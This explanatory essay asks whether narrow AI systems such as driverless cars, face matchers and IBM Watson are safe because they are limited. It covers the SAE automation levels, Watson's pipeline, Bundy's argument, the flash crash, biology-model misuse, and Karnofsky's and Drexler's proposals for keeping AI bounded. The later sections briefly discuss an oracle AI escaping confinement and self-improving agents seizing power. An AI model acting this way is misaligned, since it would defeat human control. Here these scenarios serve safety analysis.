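# Autonomous cars, facial recognition and IBM Watson as narrow AI, and whether a limited system is a safe one

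## What makes a driverless car, a face matcher and Watson narrow

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one task, or a small family of related tasks. Standard examples are driverless cars, facial recognition software and IBM Watson, the computer that beat two champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A common argument is that a narrow system cannot threaten humanity because it cannot act outside its task or change itself. Some people accept this and add that narrow systems still hurt individuals. Others want developers to keep AI narrow on purpose, doubt that the limits will last, or doubt that any clear line separates narrow from general AI. Much of the disagreement is about what "limited" means, and the three examples are limited in rather different ways.

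### Narrow, general-purpose, AGI, bounded

General-purpose AI performs many unrelated tasks. The usual example is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A single model can translate, write code and draft letters, and it counts as general-purpose even if it does some of these things badly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more demanding standard, which a system meets only if it matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

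Writers use "narrow" and "general" inconsistently. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2023), a review of ways to classify AI systems for governance, calls a system narrow if it can outperform humans on specific cognitive tasks, and general if it shows human-level intelligence across a broad range of them. Taken literally, neither definition covers a mediocre face matcher or a chatbot that does many things passably. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) discusses a 2024 scheme by Morris and colleagues that instead classifies that year's language models as "emerging AGI", its lowest level of AGI.

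The older terms "weak" and "strong" AI add further confusion. Andreu Perez, Deligianni and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a white paper for a British robotics research network, treat narrow and weak AI as the same thing and list self-driving cars, spam filters and industrial robots under it. Strong AI, in their account, is conscious and can modify its own functioning. That second requirement matters for the safety argument. If the ability to reprogram itself is part of what separates strong AI from narrow AI, then by definition no narrow system can change itself, and that conclusion does not come from examining actual cars or face matchers.

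A system is bounded if people know and limit its abilities and permitted actions in advance. This differs from narrowness, which only concerns how many kinds of thing a system can do. A car that could drive itself on any road and in all conditions would be as narrow as a robotaxi that works in one city centre, since both only drive, but it would be much less bounded.

### The driving system

The vocabulary for driverless cars comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, whose document J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task covers steering, accelerating, braking, and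 detecting and responding to objects and events, all in real time. It leaves out the strategic part of driving, such as when to travel and where to go. A passenger or a dispatching company makes those choices. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the definition too, because it intervenes only for a moment. (The standard also lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms, with little visible effect on anyone's usage.)

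Most driving systems work in a loop that repeats many times a second:

1. Sensors take readings. These are usually cameras and radar, and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.
2. Perception software turns the readings into a model of the surroundings: a cyclist eleven metres ahead, a parked van, a lane marking.
3. Prediction software estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each.
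4. Planning software picks a path for the car, trading off collision risk, traffic rules, progress and the comfort of the passengers.
5. A controller converts the path into steering and braking commands, and the loop starts again on fresh readings.

Some developers train a single neural network to cover several of these stages, but it still takes in sensor readings and controls the motion of one vehicle.

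An automated driving system operates within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developer designed it to handle. One ISO/SAE example is a Level 4 feature that drives in an urban centre within a digital boundary, or geofence, and needs no human as a backup. Another is a Level 3 feature for traffic jams on access-controlled motorways, which needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. There is no standard set of conditions that every ODD must contain. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* lists variables that manufacturers can use to explain to public agencies and the public where their fleets can operate.

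When the car reaches the edge of the ODD or something breaks, a human has to take over at Level 3. At Level 4 the system must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means a stop of some kind. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) uses two cases to show how much that phrase can cover. In the first, a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder, so stopping in a live lane is the best that any driving system could do. In the second, the car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The engine and wheels still work, but the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it also stops in the live lane. The commentary treats this second stop as a failure of the driving system, even if it was the safest move left. Under J3016 it can still count as a minimal risk condition, because the standard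 lets the condition vary with the extent of the system's own failure.

As a fix, the commentary proposes distinguishing the stop that a damaged system can achieve from the stop that people should expect of a working one. Without that minimum standard for working systems, any car that reliably stops somewhere would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would be an empty category.

Specifying an ODD does not guarantee that a car will perform as claimed within it or detect its boundary. ISO/SAE define the levels by the role that the design assigns to the system, and "not necessarily" by how it performs, so a Level 4 label is a developer's claim that needs separate evidence. A map is enough to show that the car has reached the edge of a city centre, but the car must recognise fog or a flooded road through the same sensors that these conditions may be degrading.

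### The face matcher

Face matching answers one question: how alike are these two faces?

The software first finds the face in an image, then rotates and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers called an embedding, typically a few hundred numbers long. The individual numbers don't correspond to simple features such as the length of a nose. To train the network, the developer runs a large collection of photographs through it and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce very different ones.

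Comparing two faces is then arithmetic. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*,

*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score *s* is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The operator chooses a threshold *t*, and the system reports a match whenever *s* is at least *t*. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more real ones. Someone has to decide which error is worse, and the answer differs between unlocking a phone and finding a missing child.

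The number of false matches also depends on how many faces the system compares. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one check, which compares a face with one claimed identity. A police search is usually one-to-many, comparing one face with every face in a database. As a hypothetical example, if the threshold let through one false match in every million comparisons between different people, a search of ten million photographs would produce about ten false matches on average, even if the person in the picture were not in the database. This is one reason search systems often return a ranked list of candidates for a person to check.

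Once a face matcher is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, which makes it a locked model. Enrolling a new person adds a list of numbers to the database without changing the network. The matcher also does not act on its results. A match opens a door only if a customer has connected the matcher to a lock, and it leads to an arrest only if an officer acts on it.

### Watson in 2011

IBM later gave the Watson name to many other products, but the usual example of narrow AI is the original quiz machine. According to its project leader, Ferrucci (2013), it won its match on 14 January 2011 after his team had worked on it for almost four years. The show aired a month later.

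*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), which dates from shortly before the *Jeopardy!* match, describes how the system worked. Contestants on the show are given a clue, and the first to press a buzzer may answer, with a penalty for being wrong. A player therefore needs both an answer and a good estimate of how likely it is to be right. Watson produced the answer and the estimate in stages.

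Watson began by parsing the clue, mainly to find the word that shows what type of thing the answer is. In a clue about a chess manoeuvre from the 1500s, that word is "maneuver". If a clue held two facts or a question within a question, the software broke it into parts and worked on each. It then searched its stored documents and databases for several hundred candidate answers. The list was deliberately long because Watson could not choose an answer that was missing from it. The designers aimed to have the correct answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of questions.

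A quick filter cut the candidate answers to roughly a hundred. Watson then searched again for passages that mentioned each candidate alongside the clue's terms, and more than 50 separate scoring programs rated the evidence. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974. One retrieved passage says that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counts shared words scores "Ford" and "Nixon" about equally. Another program, which compares the grammatical and logical structure of the clue and the passage, scores Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and geography, and could rule out Thoreau as a tax collector in 1594 because he was born in 1817.

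Finally, Watson merged candidates that were the same answer in different words ("Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe"), and a statistical model combined all the scores into a ranking and a confidence figure. Engineers had trained that model on questions with known answers. Watson buzzed only if its confidence was high enough given the state of the game. By 2010 it could attempt 70 percent of the questions and get about 85 percent of those right. An answer that had taken two hours on a single processor took three to five seconds when the work was spread over 2,500 cores.

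Watson had to make strategic decisions as well as answer clues. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes four: two kinds of wager, the choice of the next square on the board, and whether to buzz. IBM's researchers built a simulation of the game and used it to optimise Watson's choices.

Watson's clues ranged widely in subject but shared one format, a short text clue followed by a short factual answer. Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 distinct types of answer in a sample of 20,000 past clues, and looking the answer up in a database worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues. To keep to the format, IBM and the producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound, and clues that needed spoken instructions from the host.

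The team also tested the system on questions from a research competition called TREC. Its accuracy was about 35 percent, compared with above 50 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. Engineers then spent a few weeks adding components made for TREC and retraining the ranking model on TREC questions, and accuracy rose above 60 percent. The design worked well for both tasks, but people had to adapt the system to the second one.

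### Four limits

"Limited" can mean at least four things, and a system can be tight on one and loose on another.

- **Range of tasks:** how many kinds of thing the system can do. This is what "narrow" properly refers to, and researchers have proposed formal scales for it.
- **Means of acting:** whether the output reaches the world only through a person, or directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" when a human must interpret the output or act on it, and "physical" when the system can affect material objects itself.
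- **Ability to change itself:** whether the system can alter its own weights, code, stored memory or training process. Mökander and colleagues list something close to this, under the name "model stability", among the factors that determine how much harm a system could do.
- **Access:** which money, networks and other systems it can reach.

The table compares the three examples with a fourth system, a language-model agent from 2026. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. This one combines a language model with software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser, and keep notes between steps. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which draws on 21 earlier works, lists autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals and some form of memory among the typical attributes of such systems.

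| System | Range of tasks | Means of acting | Ability to change itself | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car (Level 4) | Driving, inside its ODD | Moves a vehicle on public roads with no person in between | Normally none; the company retrains the software and sends updates | Sensors, maps and a data link to the operator |
| Face matcher | Comparing faces | Returns a score or a list of candidates | Normally none; the developer retrains it | A database of faces, plus whatever the customer connects |
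| Watson (2011) | Answering quiz clues, with the wagers and choices of the game | Returns answers and moves within a game | No control over its own code or training; engineers handled both | Stored documents; no web access during play |
| Language-model agent (2026) | Many unrelated tasks | Returns text, and also acts through software: runs code, sends messages, operates other programs | Can often write to its own stored memory and, given permission, edit the code around it; its weights are normally out of reach | Depends on the deployment: files, the web, accounts, sometimes payments |

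The three stock examples seem much alike in their ability to change themselves, which is presumably why people group them, but they differ in their means of acting. Watson lost points in a quiz when it gave a wrong answer. A wrong face match can do serious harm, but only after a person or another machine acts on it, so in principle someone could check it first. When a driving system misjudges a pedestrian's path, there is no time for such a check, because the car is already moving and nobody is at the wheel.

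In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, a narrow system acts more freely and with greater consequences than a more general one. They score four systems on scales from 0 to 5. Waymo's robotaxi gets a 4 for autonomy (how far it operates without human direction) and a 4 for efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model rated with its tools switched on, gets a 3 on each. The two tie on goal complexity, and the language model scores higher only on generality. These ratings are two researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and an agent with the tools and permissions of 2026 would probably rate higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

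The word "autonomous" has two meanings. In the driving industry, it means that no person is steering. In the standard AI textbook by Russell and Norvig, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. A robotaxi with fixed weights is highly autonomous in the industry's sense but less so in the textbook's. Although it perceives the road for itself, it did its learning beforehand, under the company's control. Confusing the two meanings can lead someone to imagine that an autonomous car changes its own way of driving, or to conclude that a car that cannot change itself must have a person in charge of it.

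Access differs from the other three limits because it depends mostly on the installation. The same face-matching network, unchanged, can sort holiday photographs on a laptop or control the gate of a building. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make the same point about language models, noting that agents with the same underlying model can have vastly different profiles depending on the environment and tools people give them. A developer can therefore test the range of tasks in a laboratory, but someone has to check access where the system runs, and again whenever it is connected to something new.

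The argument that a narrow system is safe relies on its small range of tasks and its inability to change itself. It leaves out how the system acts and what it can reach. A robotaxi is less limited in how it can act than a chatbot without tools, which handles far more kinds of task but can act only through a person.

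## The view that narrow systems endanger people but not humanity

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the danger from AI comes from machines that are too dumb. He wrote *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) in reply to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others who had warned that AI might one day wipe out or supplant humankind. Bundy accepts that today's machines can hurt individual people but denies that they threaten humanity, and he complains that the fear of very clever machines draws attention away from the stupid ones already in use.

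### Champions at one thing

Bundy argues from four famous machines, none of which could do another's task. Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess and needed a person to move its pieces. Boss, a driverless car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a contest run by the American military research agency DARPA, but it could only drive. Watson beat the best human players at answering quiz clues but could not play chess or drive. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and it too needed a person to place its stones.

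Bundy uses these machines to argue against the idea of a "singularity", the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence and, in some accounts, starts building ever better versions of itself. He thinks the idea treats intelligence as a single scale, rather like IQ, on which every species has its place and AI is steadily climbing. Following the AI researcher and philosopher Aaron Sloman, he prefers to picture a space with many dimensions, because there are many kinds of intelligence. A program that beats the world chess champion has overtaken humans on a single scale, but in Sloman's space it has gone far in one direction and nowhere in most others, so we can infer little from its victory about how close machines are to human ability in general.

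The four machines alone do not support Bundy's whole argument. Engineers built each one to win a particular contest, so it is not surprising that each did only one thing. To conclude that later machines would be similar, Bundy needs a forecast, which he bases on the history of the field. Researchers had pursued general intelligence since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and he saw no reason to expect progress to speed up. Commonsense reasoning, widely thought essential to general intelligence, still posed many intractable problems. A "Big Switch", a program that passes each task to whichever narrow system can do it, would not integrate different abilities as people do. Bundy does not say that a machine could never have general intelligence, but he had lived through too many waves of AI hype to expect the latest one to deliver what the earlier ones had not.

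In the meantime, he worries about misplaced trust. People see a program beat everyone at Go and assume it is clever in other ways, as a human champion probably would be. They then rely on AI outside the area where it works. A medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it knows nothing about, and a self-driving car had already crashed in a situation nobody had anticipated. This kind of harm affects one patient or one street at a time, although a widely used medical program may treat many patients.

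### Where the reassurance comes from

McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) take a similar view in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*. They write that narrow systems such as Uber's automated vehicles can create safety risks but do not "at present" pose a significant threat to humanity. Their other examples of narrow AI include Facebook's facial recognition, Siri and Tesla's cars.

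Readers may give the sentence more weight than it deserves because it comes from a systematic review. McLean and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles on the risks of AGI and found 136 records. After screening and a search of bibliographies, they had 16 articles to review. They excluded any article that dealt only with narrow AI, so the review gathered no evidence on whether narrow systems could threaten humanity. Its introduction cites only one source for the claim that they do not.

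Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, wrote one of the four opinion pieces in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), also published in Spanish as *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018). He compares the AI inside ordinary products to the gears and springs of a mechanical device. A broken gear can ruin the device that contains it, but it cannot turn into a killer robot. He thinks the same is true of a bank's fraud detector or a police number-plate reader.

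Bentley goes much further than McLean and colleagues. According to a summary by STOA (2017), the Parliament's technology assessment unit, he argued at the workshop that led to the essays that AI will never have the general intelligence it would need to pose significant threats to humanity. McLean and colleagues say only that narrow systems pose no such threat at present, and they discuss AGI as a possible cause of human extinction, an idea Bentley's essay dismisses as fiction. The two sources agree that narrow systems such as number-plate readers do not currently threaten humanity, but they disagree about whether AGI could. Neither tests the claim about narrow systems against cases.

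### The argument in premises

Other writers add self-modification. McLean and colleagues describe AGI as a system that might repeatedly improve itself and alter the goals its makers gave it. Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, contrasts narrow systems, which he says cannot transfer knowledge between domains and have little or no autonomy, with an AGI that could rewrite its own code and rapidly become far more intelligent than any person. Andreu Perez and colleagues draw the line in much the same place. Put together, these sources suggest the following argument:

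1. A narrow system's skill does not leave its domain.
2. A narrow system cannot change itself, so it cannot acquire abilities or goals that its makers did not give it.
3. A system can endanger humanity only if its skill extends beyond one domain or it can change itself.
4. Therefore, a narrow system cannot endanger humanity.

The logic is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

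The claim that skill stays in its domain is easy to accept for Deep Blue or a face matcher, but doubtful for language models. Armitage classes all current AI as narrow, including systems that generate text. Yet the medical uses he cites include ChatGPT advising on antibiotics, writing discharge summaries and simplifying radiology reports. If ChatGPT is narrow, then some narrow systems do carry skill from one task to another, and the argument fails at its first step. The argument works better if language models count as general-purpose, but then it offers no reassurance about them.

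Bundy's confidence that narrow systems do not endanger humanity rests on the gap between skill in one area and skill in every area. A chess program could keep improving at chess without closing that gap. His argument therefore doesn't depend on narrow systems being unable to change themselves. He would probably reject that claim, since he describes AI systems as "increasingly self improving" and wants the methods for explaining and checking them to keep pace.

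Bentley does not need the claim either, for a different reason. He argues that even a number-plate reader that could modify itself would not become more intelligent, because intelligence grows only when a system faces new, varied and difficult problems and gains something by solving them. Reading number plates provides no such pressure. He calls this the first law of AI and takes it from research on artificial life, where programs evolve in simulated environments. If he is right, a system's makers control how intelligent it becomes, since they decide which problems it faces. But this protects people only while the makers keep the problems easy. Developers now train many models by setting them many hard, varied problems and rewarding success, which are roughly the conditions Bentley says raise intelligence.

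The premise about self-modification therefore comes mostly from authors who build it into their description of AGI, which makes it true by definition.

### Wide reach with a narrow skill

Bundy's own article contains a counterexample to the remaining premise, that large-scale danger requires broad skill or self-modification. He says that dumb machines threaten individuals and not humanity, but adds that one could threaten humanity if people were foolish enough to let it release weapons of mass destruction on its own.

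Bundy has in mind the Strategic Defense Initiative, popularly known as Star Wars, which President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller put forward in 1983. Satellites would detect the launch of Soviet missiles, and X-ray lasers would destroy them before they reached orbit. The system would have had only seconds to respond, which left no time for a person to approve the shot. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that set off the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent.

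False alarms outnumber real ones in such a system because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector raises one false alarm every ten years, and that the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in a thousand. Over a thousand years, the detector would raise about a hundred false alarms and one real one. Even a very good detector of very rare events is usually wrong when it goes off. A false alarm does little harm if a person checks it before anyone acts, but if the system fires weapons automatically, even the first false alarm may be catastrophic.

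Missile-warning systems had already produced false alarms. Bundy mentions one triggered by a rising moon and another by a flock of geese, and says that in these systems a human could stop any retaliation. He gives no source for either incident. The laser system never went into service, and he doesn't spell out how a mistaken laser shot would have led to war, so his case is an expert's argument about a design and not a record of a disaster. It is still a strong objection to the premise, because the danger came from what the designers proposed to connect the missile detector to. The detector's skill was about as narrow as any machine's could be, and nobody supposes that it would have rewritten its own software.

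One case that did happen is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within a few hours. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). The commissions took no position on the findings.

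The staff concluded that one large investor had set off the crash with an automated selling program, on a day when worries about European debt had already put the market under stress (CNNMoney, 2010). The program sold 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that traders use to bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). A trader had picked the program from a pull-down menu. The trade publication Financial Planning explained that such programs can take account of time, price and volume, but that this one used volume alone. An order of this size would usually take about five hours to fill, but this one took 20 minutes, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*.

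High-speed traders and other buyers absorbed the early sales. Then other trading systems paused because of the unusual volume, and sellers with orders already in progress could find no buyers. Some shares sold for pennies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that roughly 8,000 shares and other equities fell by between 5 and 15 percent. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348.

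Trading volume was a poor guide to how fast to sell. A rule that ties sales to volume sells faster in a busy market, whether the activity comes from willing buyers or frightened sellers. One lesson the regulators' staff drew was that heavy trading does not make a market liquid. In a liquid market, a seller can find a buyer near the current price. The staff also warned that interactions between automated programs can quickly destroy liquidity. Chilton stressed that there was no single culprit. He said traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the shock from one market to others within minutes.

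Each program in that chain could do ordinary things, such as selling contracts or buying whatever looked cheap. None needed a new skill to contribute to the crash, and testing each one alone might well have revealed nothing wrong. The flash crash did not threaten humanity, and the index had recovered most of its losses by the close. But it shows that a failure can spread across a whole financial system even when no machine involved can do more than one kind of task.

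Specialised models for biology and chemistry raise a different problem because people could also use them to cause harm deliberately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, contains the fullest recent assessment. Researchers train these models on biological or chemical data and use them to identify, classify or design molecules and other biological material. The models can speed up drug discovery and other useful research, but some could also help to design harmful substances or organisms, since both uses draw on the same knowledge. In one early demonstration, researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and set it to make them more toxic.

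Access to biological AI tools is fairly unrestricted. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that judged 23 percent of the best-performing biological tools to have high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the best-performing tools. In another survey, only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Protections for specialised tools also tend to lag behind those for general-purpose systems.

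It is uncertain how much this adds to the actual risk. AI-generated designs often fail and need laboratory testing. An attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Researchers can't easily measure the danger, because experiments that came close to weapons work could break national laws or international treaties. Most evaluations examine one tool at a time, so they may miss what several tools can do together. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps people with training or also helps beginners.

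Bengio and colleagues count some of these models as general-purpose because users can adapt them to many tasks within biology. The models are still narrow by Bundy's standard, since none of them could play chess or drive a car. But a malicious user who already has a goal and the other necessary skills can use a narrow model for the one skill they lack. Bundy's article is about machines that make mistakes and does not consider this possibility.

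These cases all show the same gap in the premise. A system with one fixed skill can do large-scale harm if people connect it to something powerful, let it interact at speed with many other systems, or use it as one part of a larger plan. A more defensible premise is that large-scale danger requires broad skill, self-modification or wide reach. The argument then covers only narrow systems with limited reach, which include most face matchers and quiz machines, depending on what people have connected them to.

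Part of the original view still holds, because neither Deep Blue nor Boss could have taken control of a missile by itself. Somebody would have had to give it control. For Bundy, that is the main lesson of Star Wars, in which he thinks people outside computer science overestimated dumb machines. He and his colleagues put their objections to scientists at the British Ministry of Defence, who privately agreed, and the project later changed into what he considers a saner programme. This is encouraging about human judgement, but it also means that safety in this case depended on people winning an argument, since no limit in the machine would have prevented the disaster.

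### Bundy's zoo and what came after

Bundy expected AI to develop into a "zoo" of very different machines, each with as much intelligence as its task required. Their areas of stupidity would gradually shrink but never disappear. He borrowed an analogy from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. People understand how birds fly and could in principle build ever more accurate artificial birds, but the cost would keep rising, and aeroplanes, helicopters and paragliders already do the job. Similarly, he thought people would have little reason to build a general intelligence when specialised machines were cheaper and good enough.

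The specialised machines Bundy expected have arrived, with driving systems and face matchers now in everyday use. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are releasing many more biological tools over time. Bundy did not expect general-purpose systems, but by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading ones every week, and the best matched or beat experts on many standard tests in law, medicine and science.

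Bundy was right that generality would be expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the bird analogy holds only if each use needs its own machine. Developers can adapt one general model to many products, which spreads the cost. A company that wants software to summarise contracts may now find it cheaper to adapt a language model than to build a specialised program.

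His description of machines that are brilliant in one area and hopeless elsewhere has held up better than his forecast. Bengio and colleagues call current systems' abilities "jagged". A system that answers graduate-level science questions may miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a simple mistake in a long task. But this unevenness now appears in systems that do thousands of things, so it no longer shows that a machine is narrow. A user who sees such a system write good code and then miscount has no simple rule for predicting where it will fail next.

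Bundy also expected people to coordinate coalitions of narrow systems, notice when a system faced a task beyond its abilities, and handle unusual cases. He meant this both as a safety measure and as an answer to the fear of mass unemployment. Software now does some of that coordination. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents can operate specialised biology tools and laboratory equipment from instructions in ordinary language. People with less training can then use tools that once required expertise. It is unclear how much this raises the overall risk, but a narrow tool that is harmless alone may be less safe when an agent can use it with twenty others.

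### Machines that announce their limits

To remedy misplaced trust, Bundy says designers should have a duty to give each system a model of its own scope and limitations. The system should use this model to detect when it is leaving the area where it works, and warn users that it needs human help or that they should not use it in that situation. He also wants systems to explain their reasoning in terms that users can follow, and software engineers to develop better ways to verify programs whose behaviour is open-ended.

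A manufacturer can easily write down what a system is for, as developers of driving systems do when they specify an operational design domain. It is much harder for the system to detect, while it is running, that a case falls outside that description.

Bundy's medical example shows why. Suppose a program can diagnose 20 diseases. Many programs of this kind compute a score *z* for each disease and convert the scores into probabilities:

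*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₂₀))

The 20 probabilities always add up to 1 because the formula has no option for "something else", so a patient with a twenty-first disease still gets a full set of probabilities. If the symptoms resemble those of a known disease, one of the 20 may be very high, and the program's diagnosis will look certain. A low top score can show that a case is ambiguous between known diseases, but it is not a reliable sign of an unknown one. Watson's confidence figure had a similar limitation. It was good enough for deciding when to buzz, but engineers had fitted it to *Jeopardy!* questions, and it didn't show whether Watson should be answering other kinds of questions.

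Designers can add a separate check that measures how far a new input lies from the training examples and raises a warning when the distance exceeds a threshold they choose. A low threshold interrupts users over harmless oddities, but raising it lets more real problems through. An input can also look ordinary by the chosen measure yet differ in the one respect that matters. Autonomous cars face this problem in fog, and how well they recognise their limits has to be measured with road data.

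Someone also has to act on a correct warning, and people who work with AI tend to defer to it. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. In a clinical study, doctors became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Both findings support Bundy's complaint that people trust these machines too much, but they also weaken his remedy, which relies on the same people to take over when the machine can't continue.

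Warnings would help more in some of the large-scale cases than in others. The trader in 2010 chose a program that ignored price on a day when the market was already unsettled, and a warning about this on the menu might have changed the choice. A warning would not have helped with a space laser that had only seconds to fire, because there would have been nobody to read it. Nor will a notice about a biology model's limits deter someone who means to misuse it. For that case, Bengio and colleagues list protections that restrict access to the riskiest tools, leave data on dangerous pathogens out of the training set, or train models to refuse certain requests. Many have had little testing, and users can remove them from models whose weights are public.

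## The view that AI should be kept narrow on purpose

Bundy expected AI to stay narrow because specialised machines would be cheaper and good enough. Other writers do not want to depend on that, because they think general AI could be dangerous. They think people should limit AI deliberately, through engineering or law, but disagree about whether it matters most to limit how a system acts, what it can do, or how far AI may help to build more AI.

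### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in 2012. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. His example, quoted in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than Karnofsky, but it has no "utility", meaning a score for the state of the world that it acts to increase. It compares routes and displays the result, and the driver decides whether to go.

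Karnofsky thought a much more capable AI could work the same way. It would score the options and show its conclusions clearly, but it would have no large effect on the world unless a person knowingly acted on them. He contrasted this with the "oracle", a common idea at the time, in which people confine an AI that has its own goals and allow it only to answer questions. Unlike a tool, an oracle might try to escape, because it would have goals that escaping could serve.

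Tool AI is limited in how it can act, but it can work on any range of tasks. A system that advised on every subject could still be a tool, while a narrow system may not be one. A robotaxi plans a route much as Google Maps does, but then drives it without a person deciding whether to follow it. A face matcher is a tool only while a person acts on its results.

The safeguard is the person who reads the advice, and it is weak if that person has no time to check or accepts everything, as people who work with AI often do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and renamed the proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". The new name makes explicit a condition that is implicit in the Google Maps example, that the planner does not rewrite itself. Critics also argue that tools tend to turn into agents because agents are more useful.

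### Many bounded services

Karnofsky imagined a single powerful system that left action to people. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, preferred many systems with limited jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls this model comprehensive AI services. Each system provides a service, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with limited time and resources. Some systems coordinate others, and some develop new services when people ask for them. Together, the systems could do almost anything, though no single one could.

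Bundy had doubted that passing tasks between narrow programs would combine their abilities the way a person does. Drexler replies, in effect, that engineers already build broad systems out of narrower parts. A self-driving car that could hold a conversation would have separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what the passenger meant. This works when engineers know in advance which components they need. For a problem nobody foresaw, Drexler's model relies on the service that develops new services, the part furthest from anything that existed in 2019.

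A service can have a limited task and still draw on broad knowledge. In Drexler's example, knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology helps a program to translate well, but the program still only turns one text into another. Developers can also restrict a component without understanding its inner workings, by controlling what information it receives, how large the model is, which tasks it trains on and what it keeps from one job to the next. Drexler adds that optimisation narrows a system further. If developers reward a translator for quality and low cost, any computing it uses for something else counts against it. Whether the result is good depends on what developers reward, and Drexler notes that companies already tune what they show people for appeal, regardless of truth.

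The model also separates learning from use. A person learns and performs with the same brain, but a company can test and release a system that no longer learns. Drexler uses driverless cars to show why this makes commercial sense. The cars send their experience to the company, which trains new software centrally and distributes it to all of them. With *N* cars on the road, the company gathers experience *N* times as fast as it would with one. A fleet of 1,000 cars therefore collects in a day what a single car would collect in almost three years. If the company fixes each new error promptly, any particular car has at most about a 1/*N* chance of encountering it. A car that learned only from its own driving would learn far more slowly, and nobody could test its changes before they reached the road.

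Drexler extends this reasoning to the most feared kind of AI, an agent that keeps rewriting itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. He claims that such agents "lose their instrumental value" even as they become easier to build. The argument runs as follows:

1. To improve itself, an AI would have to be good at the work of AI research and development.
2. Developers would have systems with that skill before they had a system able to seize power, because in the feared scenario self-improvement comes first and produces the other abilities.
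3. They could use the skill openly, as a set of research tools. One tool might search for better training methods while others tested the results.
4. With those tools, they could build whatever product a customer wanted, including agents with a fixed and limited job.
5. Sealing the same skill inside one self-modifying agent would add nothing useful, and developers would lose the chance to test parts separately, compare rival designs and have independent systems check one another.

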